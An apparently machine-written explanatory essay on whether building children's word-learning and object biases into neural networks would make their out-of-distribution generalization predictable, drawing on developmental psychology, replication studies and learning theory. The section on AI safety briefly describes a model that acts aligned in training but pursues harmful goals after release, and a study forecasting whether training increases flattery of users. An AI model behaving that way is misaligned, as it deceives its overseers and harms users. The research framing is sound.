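# Do infant learning biases make the generalization of AI models more predictable?

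## Inductive bias, and what predictable generalization means

An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over others that fit its data equally well. Psychologists use the term for children, and computer scientists use it for neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights to fit examples. Two- and three-year-olds can often work out roughly what a new noun means from one or two examples. A common explanation is that they already favour some meanings, such as those that group objects by shape. Researchers have tried to give neural networks similar preferences by changing the networks' design, the training data or the order of the data.

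One hope behind this work is that a network with a child's biases will be easier to predict on inputs unlike its training data, where its behaviour is called out-of-distribution. A network could resemble a child on such inputs and still surprise its makers, so resemblance to children and predictability need separate definitions and measurements.

### Why data never settle a generalization

*Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes a child who hears an adult say "dog" as a Dalmatian named Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, animals, Dalmatians, spotted things or Max alone. It could even mean dogs first seen before next Monday and cats first seen from then on. All of these meanings fit what the child saw.

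The philosopher W. V. O. Quine gave the problem its best-known form. A translator hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs by. "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but "undetached rabbit-part" fits the speaker's behaviour just as well, since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* stresses that this is a much stronger claim than saying the right translation is hard to know. The argument about learning needs only the weaker claim that, even if "dog" has one correct meaning, a learner cannot determine it just from seeing Max.

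The "no free lunch" theorems in machine-learning theory are a numerical version of the same point. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) prove a simple one by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with those labels. For any unseen input, equal numbers of these functions output each of the k labels.

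Suppose objects vary in three ways: ball or cube, blue or red, fuzzy or smooth. That makes eight kinds of object. Someone shows a learner the blue fuzzy ball and calls it a "dax". That leaves 2^7 = 128 ways of sorting the eight kinds into daxes and other things. The red smooth ball is a dax in 64 of them, as is each of the other kinds the learner hasn't seen, so a learner that gives all 128 equal weight has learned nothing about any kind except the one it was shown.

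The theorem is less damaging than it sounds. In its classic form, which David Wolpert published in 1996, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases across all possible two-way classification problems. Nearly all of those problems have no pattern, but Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems do. They measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real datasets compress well, and language models favour simple sequences even when their weights are still random. A general preference for simplicity can therefore help a learner on many unrelated tasks, without a special bias for each.

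A preference for simplicity does not help much with the dax, because "same shape", "same colour" and "same texture" are about equally simple. The learner needs another bias to choose between them. Much of that bias can come from experience, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that not all of it can, because learning which biases work is itself a learning problem and the same counting argument applies to it. A learner has to start with some bias in order to acquire a better one.

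### One blue fuzzy ball

In *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, Griffiths represents a learner's bias as a prior, the probability the learner gives to each hypothesis before seeing the data. The prior reflects everything that makes a hypothesis seem plausible, including experience in other domains and the limits of working memory, so it need not be innate.

Suppose that a child, or a model, hears "dax" for the blue fuzzy ball and considers three rules. Daxes are things of the same shape (prior 0.7), things of the same colour (0.2) or things of the same texture (0.1). The figures are invented, though the order follows young children's usual preference for shape. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a rule h after the data d:

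p(h | d) = p(d | h) p(h) / Σ p(d | h′) p(h′)

The term p(d | h), the likelihood, is the probability of the data if the rule is true, and the sum runs over all the rules. The three rules fit the ball equally well, so they share one likelihood, c. For the shape rule:

p(shape | d) = 0.7c / (0.7c + 0.2c + 0.1c) = 0.7

The c cancels. The colour rule likewise stays at 0.2 and the texture rule at 0.1, so the posterior (the probabilities after the data) equals the prior. Xu and Tenenbaum find the probability that a new object is a dax by adding up the posteriors of all the rules that cover it. Only the shape rule covers a red smooth ball, so the ball has a 0.7 probability of being a dax. The colour and texture rules both cover a blue fuzzy cube, so its probability is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A learner that picks the more likely answer for each object will decide that the ball is a dax and the cube is not.

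If we swap the priors for shape and colour but show the learner the same blue fuzzy ball, both answers reverse. The red smooth ball drops to 0.2 and the cube rises to 0.8.

The assumption of equal likelihoods can fail. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, the learner assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from the things the word covers, so a rule that covers fewer things gives each of them a higher probability. If a room has 100 balls, 100 blue things and only 10 fuzzy ones, the likelihoods become 1/100, 1/100 and 1/10, and the posteriors are about 0.37 for shape, 0.11 for colour and 0.53 for texture. The texture rule is now the most probable, because the speaker would be unlikely to pick one of the few fuzzy objects if the word had nothing to do with fuzziness. An observer who knows the learner's prior but not how it thinks speakers choose examples would predict the wrong answer.

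### Accurate, human-like, predictable, steerable

People who say that a model "generalizes well" may have any of four properties in mind.

Accuracy is the most familiar measure of generalization. Researchers measure it under shift, using test sets that deliberately differ from the training data. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) gives two examples from a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues built the HANS test set to expose models that rely on superficial cues, and Nie and colleagues built ANLI over several rounds so that models would keep making mistakes on it. Measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which in the dax example depends on what the speaker meant.

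Human-like generalization is out-of-distribution behaviour that matches what people do on the same inputs, including their errors, so measuring it requires data on people. Griffiths describes an experiment with 32 chains of nine people, in which each person learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. In theory, such a chain drifts towards its members' shared bias. Twenty-eight chains ended in a rising straight line and the other four in a falling one. A model that drew rising lines through sparse data would therefore be human-like, whatever the true relation was.

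Generalization is predictable if an observer can forecast a model's out-of-distribution behaviour before testing it, whether or not that behaviour is correct. One measure is run-to-run variation, which is how often copies of a model disagree on new inputs when their training differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance elements such as the starting weights. The copies may all agree and still do something nobody expected, so a second measure scores forecasts that people or programs make in advance. A common choice is the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

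*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this score to language models. Its benchmark has more than 5,000 questions about whether further training on a given dataset will make a given model worse in a stated way, such as flattering its users more. The best forecaster scored 0.134. The answer was yes in only about 22% of the test cases, so a forecaster who said 22% every time would score about 0.17, which makes the gain over guessing smaller than a comparison with 0.25 suggests. Two leading language models that were given only the question and a sample of the training data were right 48.8% and 51.0% of the time on a balanced set of cases, which is close to chance.

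Generalization is steerable when a designer can change out-of-distribution behaviour in an intended direction by a known intervention. The measure is the size and direction of the response, and it should include unwanted responses. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) tried to raise 24 behavioural traits one at a time in language models, by prompting or by training. In 216 of 240 attempts, the chosen trait moved the intended way by at least a set minimum. Other traits also moved, typically by about a quarter as much. Forecasts based on the assumption that traits vary together in a trained model as they do in human personalities had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with these side effects (1 would be a perfect ordering). Forecasts based on the effects of the same training on other models reached 0.71. The models were thus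 fairly steerable on the chosen trait, but the side effects were much less predictable, especially from human personality.

### Predictable and wrong, human-like and hard to forecast

The dax example can separate all four properties. The table compares three learners on the red smooth ball. The first always acts on its most probable rule. The second picks a rule at random in proportion to its probability, so it uses the shape rule 70% of the time. The third gives the shape rule a prior of 1 and treats any example that contradicts it as a mistake. All three are compared with imaginary children who pick rules at random in the 70:20:10 proportions.

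| Learner | Calls the red smooth ball a dax | Agrees with a randomly chosen child | Best expected Brier score | Calls it a dax after someone also names a blue smooth cube "dax" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the likeliest rule | always | 70% | 0 | never |
| Picks a rule at random | 70% of the time | 58% | 0.21 | never |
| Has only the shape rule | always | 70% | 0 | always |

If the speaker meant "blue", the learner that acts on its likeliest rule is wrong about both the ball and the blue fuzzy cube. It is still fully predictable, because anyone who knows its prior can forecast both errors. The learner with only the shape rule is just as predictable, but no example can correct it. For the other two learners, the blue smooth cube rules out both shape and texture, leaving only colour. A bias strong enough to guarantee a forecast can therefore prevent the designer from steering the learner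 with examples.

Griffiths uses curve fitting to show the same difference between predictability and accuracy. He drew 100 samples of ten noisy points from a quadratic function and fitted each sample with a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial. The straight lines hardly varied from sample to sample and were all wrong in the same way. The eighth-degree curves were close to the true function on average but differed greatly from one another. The quadratics were both consistent and accurate because their bias happened to match the true function. With 100 points per sample, the choice between quadratic and eighth-degree curves had little effect on the variation, so a bias improves predictability most when data are scarce.

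The learner that picks its rule at random is the most human-like of the three as a population, because it reproduces the children's 70:30 split exactly. It is also the hardest to forecast. An observer who knows its prior exactly can do no better than forecast 0.7, for an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which is close to the 0.25 of someone who knows nothing. The same observer could forecast the total for a thousand such learners very well, since about 700 of them will say yes. The ranking reverses when agreement is measured case by case, since the two learners that never vary match a given child 70% of the time and the random one only 58%. Anyone who calls a model human-like therefore has to specify whether it matches the split across a population or the answers of individual children.

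Real children may sometimes behave like the random learner. In *Rational variability in children's causal inferences*, Denison, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) showed 40 four- and five-year-olds a bag of 20 red blocks and 5 blue ones, let a block fall unseen into a machine and asked for its colour. Red was the better guess for every child, yet only 28 of the 40 chose it first. The researchers propose that children sample hypotheses in proportion to their probability, but the evidence is only suggestive. With a 75:25 bag, 15 of 25 children chose the more common colour, which chance could explain. The sampling account also fitted the data only slightly better than an account in which children try to pick the most likely colour but sometimes make mistakes. The paper also cites language-learning studies in which children stick to the most common option more than adults do. Children's guesses about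 a new word may therefore vary less than their guesses about a machine.

### Why AI safety researchers care

Developers can test a model only on the inputs they think to try, but after release it will face situations they didn't test. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats this as a problem of inductive bias. It notes that training data fix behaviour only on a narrow slice of inputs, and that infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. Which function a model learns depends on biases from its architecture, its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the order of its training data and several other design choices. In the worst case, a model behaves exactly as an aligned one would in training but pursues harmful goals after release.

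The agenda calls for researchers to understand and steer these biases, so its aims include predictability and steerability, but not human-likeness. Training runs with identical architectures can produce qualitatively different solutions, and the agenda raises the question of how much a model's generalization depends on its random starting point. According to the agenda, most current explanations of out-of-distribution failures in language models are after-the-fact stories, and few are theories that could have predicted the failure. Learning theory is among the fields that UK AISI lists for the first 60 grants of its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025.

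## The biases children use to generalize from few examples

In the dax example, children were assumed to prefer shape, colour and texture in the proportions 70:20:10. Psychologists have measured real children's preferences since the 1980s, mostly with two kinds of test. In a forced-choice test, a child hears a new word and picks one object from a small set, which shows directly how the child generalizes. In a looking-time test, which works with babies who cannot yet point or follow instructions, researchers compare how long the child looks at different events. A longer look shows only that the child noticed a difference, so researchers have to infer how the child generalizes.

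### Same shape, same name

Landau, Smith and Jones published the founding experiment on the shape bias in 1988. They showed two- and three-year-olds an unfamiliar U-shaped wooden object, told them it was a dax, and asked which of several other unfamiliar objects was also a dax. Some differed from the first object in shape, others in size or material. The children most often chose the object with the same shape, even when it differed in texture or size, according to Macmillan's *Shape bias*, a textbook figure adapted from the study.

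Adults have a similar preference. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, showed 30 English-speaking adults pictures of things with made-up names and altered versions of the same pictures. The adults were less willing to keep the name when the shape changed than when the texture changed.

Whether children choose by shape depends on what the experimenter asks. Three- and four-year-olds asked to pick something that "goes with" the first object did not favour shape, which suggested that the bias is specific to naming. But Diesendruck and Bloom's *How Specific is the Shape Bias?* found that three-year-olds chose by shape both when extending a name and when picking another object of the same kind. The bias therefore seems to apply to questions about kinds of thing, whether or not the question includes a new word.

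How children extend a name also depends on what they know about the object. Preschoolers who see what an unfamiliar tool does will extend its name to other tools that do the same thing, even if their shapes differ. But three-year-olds also use shape where it is a poor guide, as with soft things that change shape when handled. An observer who knew only that children prefer shape would predict the second result but get the first wrong.

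### Whole objects, kinds and one name each

A child who extends "dax" by shape already assumes that the word names the whole object, not its handle or colour, and that it names a kind of thing. Psychologists call these the whole-object assumption and the taxonomic assumption.

Markman and Hutchinson tested the taxonomic assumption in 1984 with two- and three-year-olds. The children saw a picture of a dog and had to match it either with a different breed of dog or with dog food. Without a name, they often matched the dog with its food, since the two go together in daily life. When the experimenter gave the dog an unfamiliar name, the children were more likely to choose the other dog. Later experiments found the same shift in 18-month-olds.

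Mutual exclusivity is the tendency to assume that an object has only one name. In 1988 Markman and Wachtel showed three-year-olds a familiar object, such as a cup, next to one they had no name for, such as a pair of tongs, and asked for the "dax", a made-up word. The children chose the unnamed object about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The same paper has some of the best evidence for the whole-object assumption. The experimenter said a new word, showed a picture and asked whether the word meant the whole object or one part of it. Children chose the part on only 20% of trials when the object was unfamiliar, but on 57% when they already had a name for it. Mutual exclusivity helps children learn words such as "fin", which the whole-object assumption would otherwise block. *The role of speaker accuracy and mutual exclusivity* adds that children who see only a familiar object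 may also take a new word as the name of one of its attributes. Because the two biases favor different meanings when the object is familiar, an observer who knows both can predict whether a child will choose the part little better than chance.

*The development of a word learning strategy* (Halberda, 2003) tested younger children for mutual exclusivity. It measured looking time, which is often more sensitive than pointing, and counted a success when children looked more at a new object after hearing "dax" than they had before. The 17-month-olds did this, the 16-month-olds showed no preference, and the 14-month-olds looked more at the familiar object. The response at 14 months was therefore somewhat predictable, but it was the opposite of what the bias predicts.

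### What babies expect of solid objects

Expectations about physical objects appear much earlier than biases about words. Researchers usually test these expectations by repeating an event until the baby loses interest, a process called habituation, and then showing two new events. If the baby looks longer at one of them, the researchers conclude that it surprised the baby more.

In 1983, Kellman and Spelke tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single object. The babies watched a rod move from side to side behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers removed the block and showed either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. The babies looked longer at the two pieces, which suggests they had taken the moving rod for one continuous object.

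In 1985, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested whether babies also expect a hidden object to go on existing and one solid object not to pass through another. Five-month-olds first watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then placed a box in its path. The screen stopped at the box in one event and completed the half-circle in the other, as though the box had vanished. The babies looked longer at the full swing, and Baillargeon later reported the same effect in some babies of three and a half months.

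Critics of the experiment, including Cashon and Cohen, pointed out that the full swing was also the movement the babies had watched during habituation. Babies who have not finished taking in an event sometimes prefer to see it again, so a longer look may reflect familiarity rather than surprise. This objection is weaker against the rod experiment, because both final displays were new.

### Rules at seven months

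The most famous study of abstract rules in infancy also used looking times. In 1999, Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech made of three-syllable strings. Some babies heard only ABA strings, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard only ABB strings, such as "ga ti ti". All of them then heard both patterns in new syllables. The test speech played for as long as the baby looked towards a light, so looking time measured how long the baby chose to listen.

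*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results of three experiments by Marcus and colleagues. In the first, 15 of 16 babies listened longer to the pattern they had not heard before, by 40% on average. The second removed a possible clue in the consonants, and again 15 of 16 babies listened longer to the new pattern. The third compared AAB with ABB, so that babies could not succeed just by noticing that one pattern contained an immediate repetition. All 16 listened longer to the new pattern. Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies learn rules with variables, which apply to any syllable. Marcus also argued that simple recurrent networks, an early type of neural network, could not generalize in this way, so the experiment also became a test for neural networks.

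Many follow-up studies seemed to support the finding, but with much smaller effects. The three original experiments had effects of 0.76 to 1.19 standard deviations, a measure of how much individual scores vary. When Rabagliati and colleagues pooled 91 later results, the average effect was 0.25, and about 0.4 for speech and other meaningful material.

*Robustness of the rule‐learning effect in 7‐month‐old infants* (Geambașu, Spit and colleagues, 2022) collects other warning signs. Rabagliati's team found signs of publication bias, meaning that failed studies were probably less likely to be published. Gerken had mentioned in a footnote that a pilot with seven-month-olds did not reproduce the result. The nine-month-olds in Gerken's main study did tell the patterns apart, but they listened longer to the familiar one. Researchers have accepted a preference for either the familiar or the new pattern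 as a sign of learning, which gives a study two ways to find an effect.

Geambașu and colleagues then repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 96 seven-month-olds in four Dutch laboratories, using the original syllable recordings. The babies listened to both patterns for equally long.

A larger test by ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together, found no effect. Visser and colleagues analysed data from 650 babies aged 5 to 12 months, tested in 30 laboratories in 16 countries. The upper end of their 95% confidence interval was about 3% more listening time for the new pattern, compared with 40% in the first experiment in 1999. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, was about 30 in favour of no effect. It depends heavily on the chosen priors, so the narrow confidence interval is the stronger evidence. Age,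 exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looking made no difference.

The new study could have missed a real ability, because its syllables were different from the original ones and the researchers had evened out differences in pitch and length that might have helped the first group of babies. But the Dutch team used the original recordings and also found no effect. One laboratory mistakenly played the speech for four minutes instead of two, and its babies showed no effect either. Only 19 babies closely matched the original group in age, language and method, which is too few for a firm conclusion. Some babies may still learn such rules under other conditions. But learning a rule that applies to any syllables should not depend on which syllables the babies hear, and rule learning at seven months no longer counts as an established bias.

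Other large replications have had mixed results. ManyBabies 1 confirmed that babies prefer the sing-song speech that adults use with them. ManyBabies 2 cast doubt on the well-known finding that toddlers anticipate people's actions from what those people know, and ManyBabies 4 cast doubt on the well-known finding that babies prefer helpful characters. None of the four projects tested the shape bias, mutual exclusivity or expectations about solid objects. The evidence for those comes mainly from many smaller studies.

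### Categories in the brain at two months

Brain imaging can detect structure that babies do not yet reveal through their behaviour. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned 130 awake two-month-olds using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. They obtained usable data from 101 of the babies, who saw three different pictures from each of 12 categories of animals and objects.

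The researchers compared the patterns of brain activity for each pair of pictures, mainly in the ventral visual cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that adults use to recognise objects. Pictures from the same category produced more similar patterns than pictures from different ones, even after accounting for colour, size, elongation and compactness. The patterns also differed between animate and inanimate things. Their correlation with a perfect animate–inanimate split was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In earlier studies of looking behaviour, this distinction did not appear until about ten months.

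Other regions were less adult-like. In the lateral occipitotemporal cortex, on the side of the brain, the two-month-olds' patterns correlated only 0.12 with adults', compared with 0.58 in the ventral region.

These categories are a possible source of biases more than a bias, because the babies did not have to extend anything to a new case. A baby whose brain responds similarly to two animals may later find it easier to give them one name, but the experiment did not test that. The results also describe groups, because O'Doherty and colleagues averaged across pairs of different babies to get a clear signal. They found no special resemblance between the same baby's patterns at two and nine months.

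### Which biases belong to infants

Most of the biases in this field are not infant biases if infancy means the first year of life. The table gives the age of the children in each original experiment and the earliest age at which there is evidence for the bias.

| Bias | Age in the founding experiment | Where the evidence begins |
|---|---|---|
| Objects are solid, continuous and persistent | 4–5 months | about 3½ months |
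| Abstract rules over syllables | 7 months | no effect at 5–12 months in the largest study |
| A new word names a whole object | 3 years | about 12 months |
| A new word names a kind of thing | 2–3 years | about 18 months |
| An object has only one name | 3 years | about 17 months |
| Things with the same name share a shape | 2–3 years | grows from about 17 months |

Some of these ages may still fall. Bleijlevens and Behne (2024) describe mutual exclusivity as robust from 17 months but cite a 2021 study with evidence from younger children. The age for the shape bias rests on a small study by Gershkoff-Stowe and Smith, which Nursery World's *Shape and the first hundred nouns* summarises. They tested eight children every three weeks, starting when each child could say fewer than 25 nouns. Attention to shape grew as the children learned more nouns. (Whether learning nouns causes the bias is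 a separate question, which a 2002 training study of toddlers addressed.)

The label "infant" best fits expectations about solid objects. Mutual exclusivity and the shape bias, which researchers have most often tried to give to neural networks, appear in toddlers who already know some words. Mutual exclusivity could hardly appear before a child knows any words, because the child has to know one name for an object before rejecting a second.

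### Substances, and learners of Japanese

The shape bias works for solid objects but not for substances like sand, which is still called sand whatever shape it takes. In an experiment in Soja's thesis, *Ontological Constraints on 2-Year-Olds' Induction of Word Meanings*, two-year-olds learned a new word for either a solid object or a non-solid substance. They extended the object's name to something of the same shape but a different material and colour, while for the substance they chose the same material and ignored its shape.

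English grammar marks a similar distinction, as in "a cup" but "some sand". Soja found no relation between a child's use of this grammar and success at the task. Children also did no better when they heard the new word in a phrase whose grammar showed whether it named an object or a substance. Both results are evidence against the idea that children learn to separate objects from substances by learning the grammar.

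Japanese is a stronger test because its grammar does not divide nouns this way. In a 1997 study, Imai and Gentner compared English- and Japanese-speaking children aged two and up. Each child heard a new word for a complex object such as a wooden whisk, a simple object such as a kidney-shaped piece of wax, or a substance such as sand laid out in an S. The child then chose between something of the same shape in another material and the same material in another shape.

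English and Japanese learners both extended the names of complex objects by shape and treated those objects differently from substances. English learners also tended to choose by shape for the piece of wax, while Japanese learners had no clear preference. Japanese learners chose by material more consistently for substances. A child's shape bias is therefore enough to predict their answer about a whisk in either language, but predicting their answer about a lump of wax also requires knowing which language they are learning.

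### Age, vocabulary and a second language

Mutual exclusivity has the best data on how a bias varies. Lewis, Cristiano and colleagues (2020), in *The role of developmental change and linguistic experience*, pooled 146 results from 48 papers. For typically developing children who chose between a familiar and a new object, the average effect was 1.37 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The effect size d is the gap between the children's average score and chance, divided by the standard deviation. It rose steeply with age:

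d = −5.69 + 2.08 × ln(age in months)

The formula gives about 0.3 at 18 months, 0.9 at two years and 1.8 at three. It crosses zero between 15 and 16 months, close to the age at which Halberda's children changed from preferring the familiar object to preferring the new one. But the curve combines studies that used different methods at different ages, so part of the rise may come from the differences in method. When Lewis and colleagues gave the same test to 154 two- and three-year-olds, the rise with age was much smaller.

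In that test, children who knew more words showed stronger mutual exclusivity, and age did not reliably add to the prediction once vocabulary was known. One reason is that a child has to be sure of a familiar object's name to rule that object out. *Children's level of word knowledge predicts their exclusion of familiar objects* (Grassmann, Schulze and Tomasello, 2015) reports a study of 66 German-speaking children aged two to four. Each child took part in two sessions, one with familiar objects whose names the child could say and one with objects whose names the child could only understand. How readily the children excluded a familiar object depended on how well they knew its name.

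A second experiment by Lewis and colleagues tested this cause directly. Each child saw a new object and heard its name once, twice or three times. The experimenter then used another new word, and the child had to decide whether it meant that object or one without a name. Children chose the unnamed object more often when they had heard the first name more times. The fitted model implies that a child of the study's average age, about three and a half, would choose the unnamed object 46% of the time after one repetition and 69% after three.

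Children who grow up with two languages hear two names for one thing, so they have less reason to expect only one. Several teams, including Houston-Price, Caloghiris and Raviglione (2010) in *Language experience shapes the development of the mutual exclusivity bias*, have found a weaker bias in these children. Across 12 results from multilingual children, Lewis and colleagues found an average effect of 0.57, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 1.28. After they adjusted for age, the difference from monolingual children was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

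*The effects of linguistic experience on the flexible use of mutual exclusivity* (2015) reports that the difference between monolingual and bilingual children grows with age, with older monolingual children relying more on one name per object and older bilingual children accepting overlapping names more easily. *When Language Background Does Not Matter* (2025) found that both groups use mutual exclusivity to learn new words. The bias is probably weaker in bilingual children, but this is not certain, and the size of the difference probably depends on age and on the task.

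### Forecasting one child's choice

In the first experiment by Lewis and colleagues, 154 children chose the new object over a familiar one on 84% of trials. We can use this rate to estimate how much a bias helps in forecasting an individual child's choices. An observer who forecasts 0.84 for every choice can expect a Brier score of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.13, well below the 0.25 for someone who always forecasts 0.5. About one choice in six will still go the other way.

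Some of those misses probably have nothing to do with the bias, since the same children touched the familiar object on only 89% of trials when asked for it by name. Inattention or a slip of the finger could explain many of the misses. Adults make fewer such mistakes, and in a 1992 study by Golinkoff and colleagues, they chose the new object every time.

Getting to know a particular child would probably improve an observer's predictions only a little, because luck can explain most of the spread in children's scores. Each child faced four trials of this kind. If every child had the same 84% chance on each trial, luck alone would give their average scores a standard deviation of 0.18. The actual figure was 0.21.

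The test's reliability also supports this. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of questions ranks people, was between 0.54 and 0.60 for the eight mutual exclusivity trials (the four above and four in which both objects were new). If those trials are interchangeable, a child's answers on any two of them have a correlation of only about 0.14. Seeing seven of a child's answers would then improve the expected Brier score for the eighth from about 0.16 to about 0.15.

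It helps the observer more to know how well the child knows the familiar object's name, how many languages the child hears, whether the new thing is solid and how the experimenter words the question. Even with those details, the observer could still only estimate the probability of what one child would do on one trial.

The forecast also covers only a child's immediate choice, not whether the child will remember the word. In a 2008 study by Horst and Samuelson, two-year-olds usually matched a new word to the new object but did poorly when tested on the same word five minutes later. Bredemann and Vlach (2021) found in *Where's the Advantage?* that preschoolers remembered words they had matched through mutual exclusivity no better than words they had matched in other ways.

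## Three answers: foreseeable, data-driven, or only more human-like

Someone who knows a child's biases can predict the child's answers better than chance, though far from perfectly. Researchers disagree about whether this would also be true of a neural network with those biases. Some expect the biases to make its generalization foreseeable. Others think networks don't need them, because varied data and a general preference for simple functions already make networks generalize as people expect. A more sceptical view is that such a network would resemble children on the tests that define the biases but be no easier to predict elsewhere.

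Most of the work behind these views is about how quickly or how well machines can learn, with little on whether observers can predict how they will generalize. Using it to argue about predictability requires extra premises, which are often the most doubtful part of the argument.

### The case for sharing children's biases

Training a network is like walking downhill in a landscape where each point is a setting of the weights and its height is the error on the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, suggest that this landscape has many valleys that attract a learner with weak biases equally. Where the network ends up then depends, more or less arbitrarily, on the starting weights and the order of the examples. They base this on training 100 copies of the language model BERT, which scored alike on familiar kinds of sentences but not on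 unfamiliar ones. People, by contrast, tend to reach similar generalizations about language even though they heard very different sentences as children. McCoy and colleagues propose that a stronger inductive bias could help guide a network toward some valleys over others.

Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue more broadly in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that a learner whose conclusions go far beyond its data must be drawing on strong prior knowledge. They call the earliest such knowledge "start-up software". It includes intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and go on existing, and intuitive psychology, the understanding that other people have goals and beliefs. They claim that children have this knowledge before they meet most new tasks and that it helps them learn those tasks quickly, but they take no position on whether it is innate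 or learned.

With two further premises about observers, these ideas give the following argument:

1. Many functions fit the training data equally well, and a learner with weak biases ends up with one of them more or less arbitrarily.
2. A strong bias removes most of that choice, so copies of a network that has one will generalize alike.
3. Adults keep the biases they had as children, so they can anticipate what a learner with the same biases will do.
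4. A network that acquires some of children's biases will also generalize as people do on other tasks.
5. Therefore people can foresee how such a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

Premises 1 and 2 explain only why copies of a network would agree with one another, so the conclusion also needs premises 3 and 4.

Some evidence suggests that adults keep children's biases. Spelke (2023), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, describes six systems of core knowledge that emerge early in infancy and keep working throughout life. Adults also tend to extend a made-up name to objects of the same shape. But not every childhood bias lasts. According to *A promise of LLMs*, children who hear inconsistent language make it more regular, while adult learners often do not. An adult who relied on intuition to predict how a network with that bias would generalize might therefore be wrong.

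Premise 4 is a conjecture that some AI alignment researchers find intuitively plausible. They expect a model with human-like biases on one task to generalize in human-like ways on others, and likewise for machine-like biases. If they are right, an observer could learn a lot about a model from a few tests. Otherwise, designers would have to instil and test every bias separately.

The conjecture is easier to believe for some biases than for others. Lake and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to predict how balls bounce in a box. If it has learned something like Newton's laws, its predictions should also hold for more balls, balls of other shapes, and boxes of different sizes or at different angles. A preference for naming things by shape has no such obvious consequences outside naming. The case for intuitive psychology has a separate weakness. Lake and colleagues rely partly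 on findings that babies distinguish helpful from unhelpful characters, and ManyBabies 4 has since cast doubt on the best-known of these.

Shared biases might also make a network easier to steer. Lake and colleagues list eleven new goals that a person could adopt without retraining in the Atari game *Frostbite*, such as getting the lowest possible score or beating a friend by only a little. The game-playing networks of the time would have needed retraining for a new goal, or even for a change in the colour of the objects. Those networks are long out of date, but the example shows how knowledge of objects and goals could let a designer redirect a learner with a simple instruction.

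A teacher who shares the learner's biases can also choose better examples. If "dax" means "blue", a teacher who expects the learner to generalize by shape will know to show it a blue smooth cube as well as the blue fuzzy ball.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* contrasts "the creative 4-year-old and the predictable AI". This does not refute the argument for modelling predictable machines on young children, because a child can be inventive in play and still be fairly consistent about what a new noun means. It does suggest that designers who want predictability should copy particular biases rather than all of a child's behaviour.

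### The case for varied data

In computer chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first tried to build in human knowledge of the task. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that this helped for a while but eventually held back progress. General methods based on search and learning overtook this approach each time because they could use ever more computing power. Sutton therefore advises designers to build in no simple ideas about space, objects or agents, only "meta-methods" that can discover such things.

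This advice rules out hand-building most of the start-up software that Lake and colleagues describe, but not training a network to learn the same knowledge from data. Sutton's evidence is also about performance. A search program beat the world chess champion in 1997, which showed that the program was strong but not that anyone could foresee its moves.

Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, apply a similar idea to babies. A foundation model is a large network that learns from broad data, usually by predicting parts of its own input, and that developers then adapt to many tasks. A common explanation for why human babies stay helpless for so long is that they are born with immature brains. Cusack and colleagues argue that newborn human brains are not especially immature compared with those of other species. They propose that babies spend the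 helpless period learning general representations of the world, which later make it easier to learn to walk and talk.

Babies have few other ways to learn at this stage. They know very few words before about eight months, so they can't learn much from names, and they can do little with their bodies to earn rewards. But their senses supply plenty of data. Cusack and colleagues estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million objects a year, and hears a million words a month.

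Cusack and colleagues also describe the problem that worried McCoy and colleagues. A large network can solve any one task in many ways, and if it trains only on that task, it often picks up quirks of the dataset. Cusack and colleagues propose training the network broadly first. Generic networks with generic goals, such as predicting what comes next, can generalize widely if they are large enough and see enough varied data. McCoy and colleagues suggest more representative training sets as an alternative to stronger biases. But BERT had already been trained on a large body of general text before McCoy and colleagues trained their copies on the new task, so broad training does not always prevent arbitrary choices.

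The argument for relying on data runs as follows:

1. Varied data contain most of the structure that people use when they generalize, and a large generic network can learn it.
2. Where several functions still fit the data, ordinary training favours the simpler ones.
3. The generalization people expect is usually the simplest one that fits.
4. Therefore a network with enough varied data will usually generalize as people expect without any special bias, and an observer who wants to forecast its behaviour should study the data.

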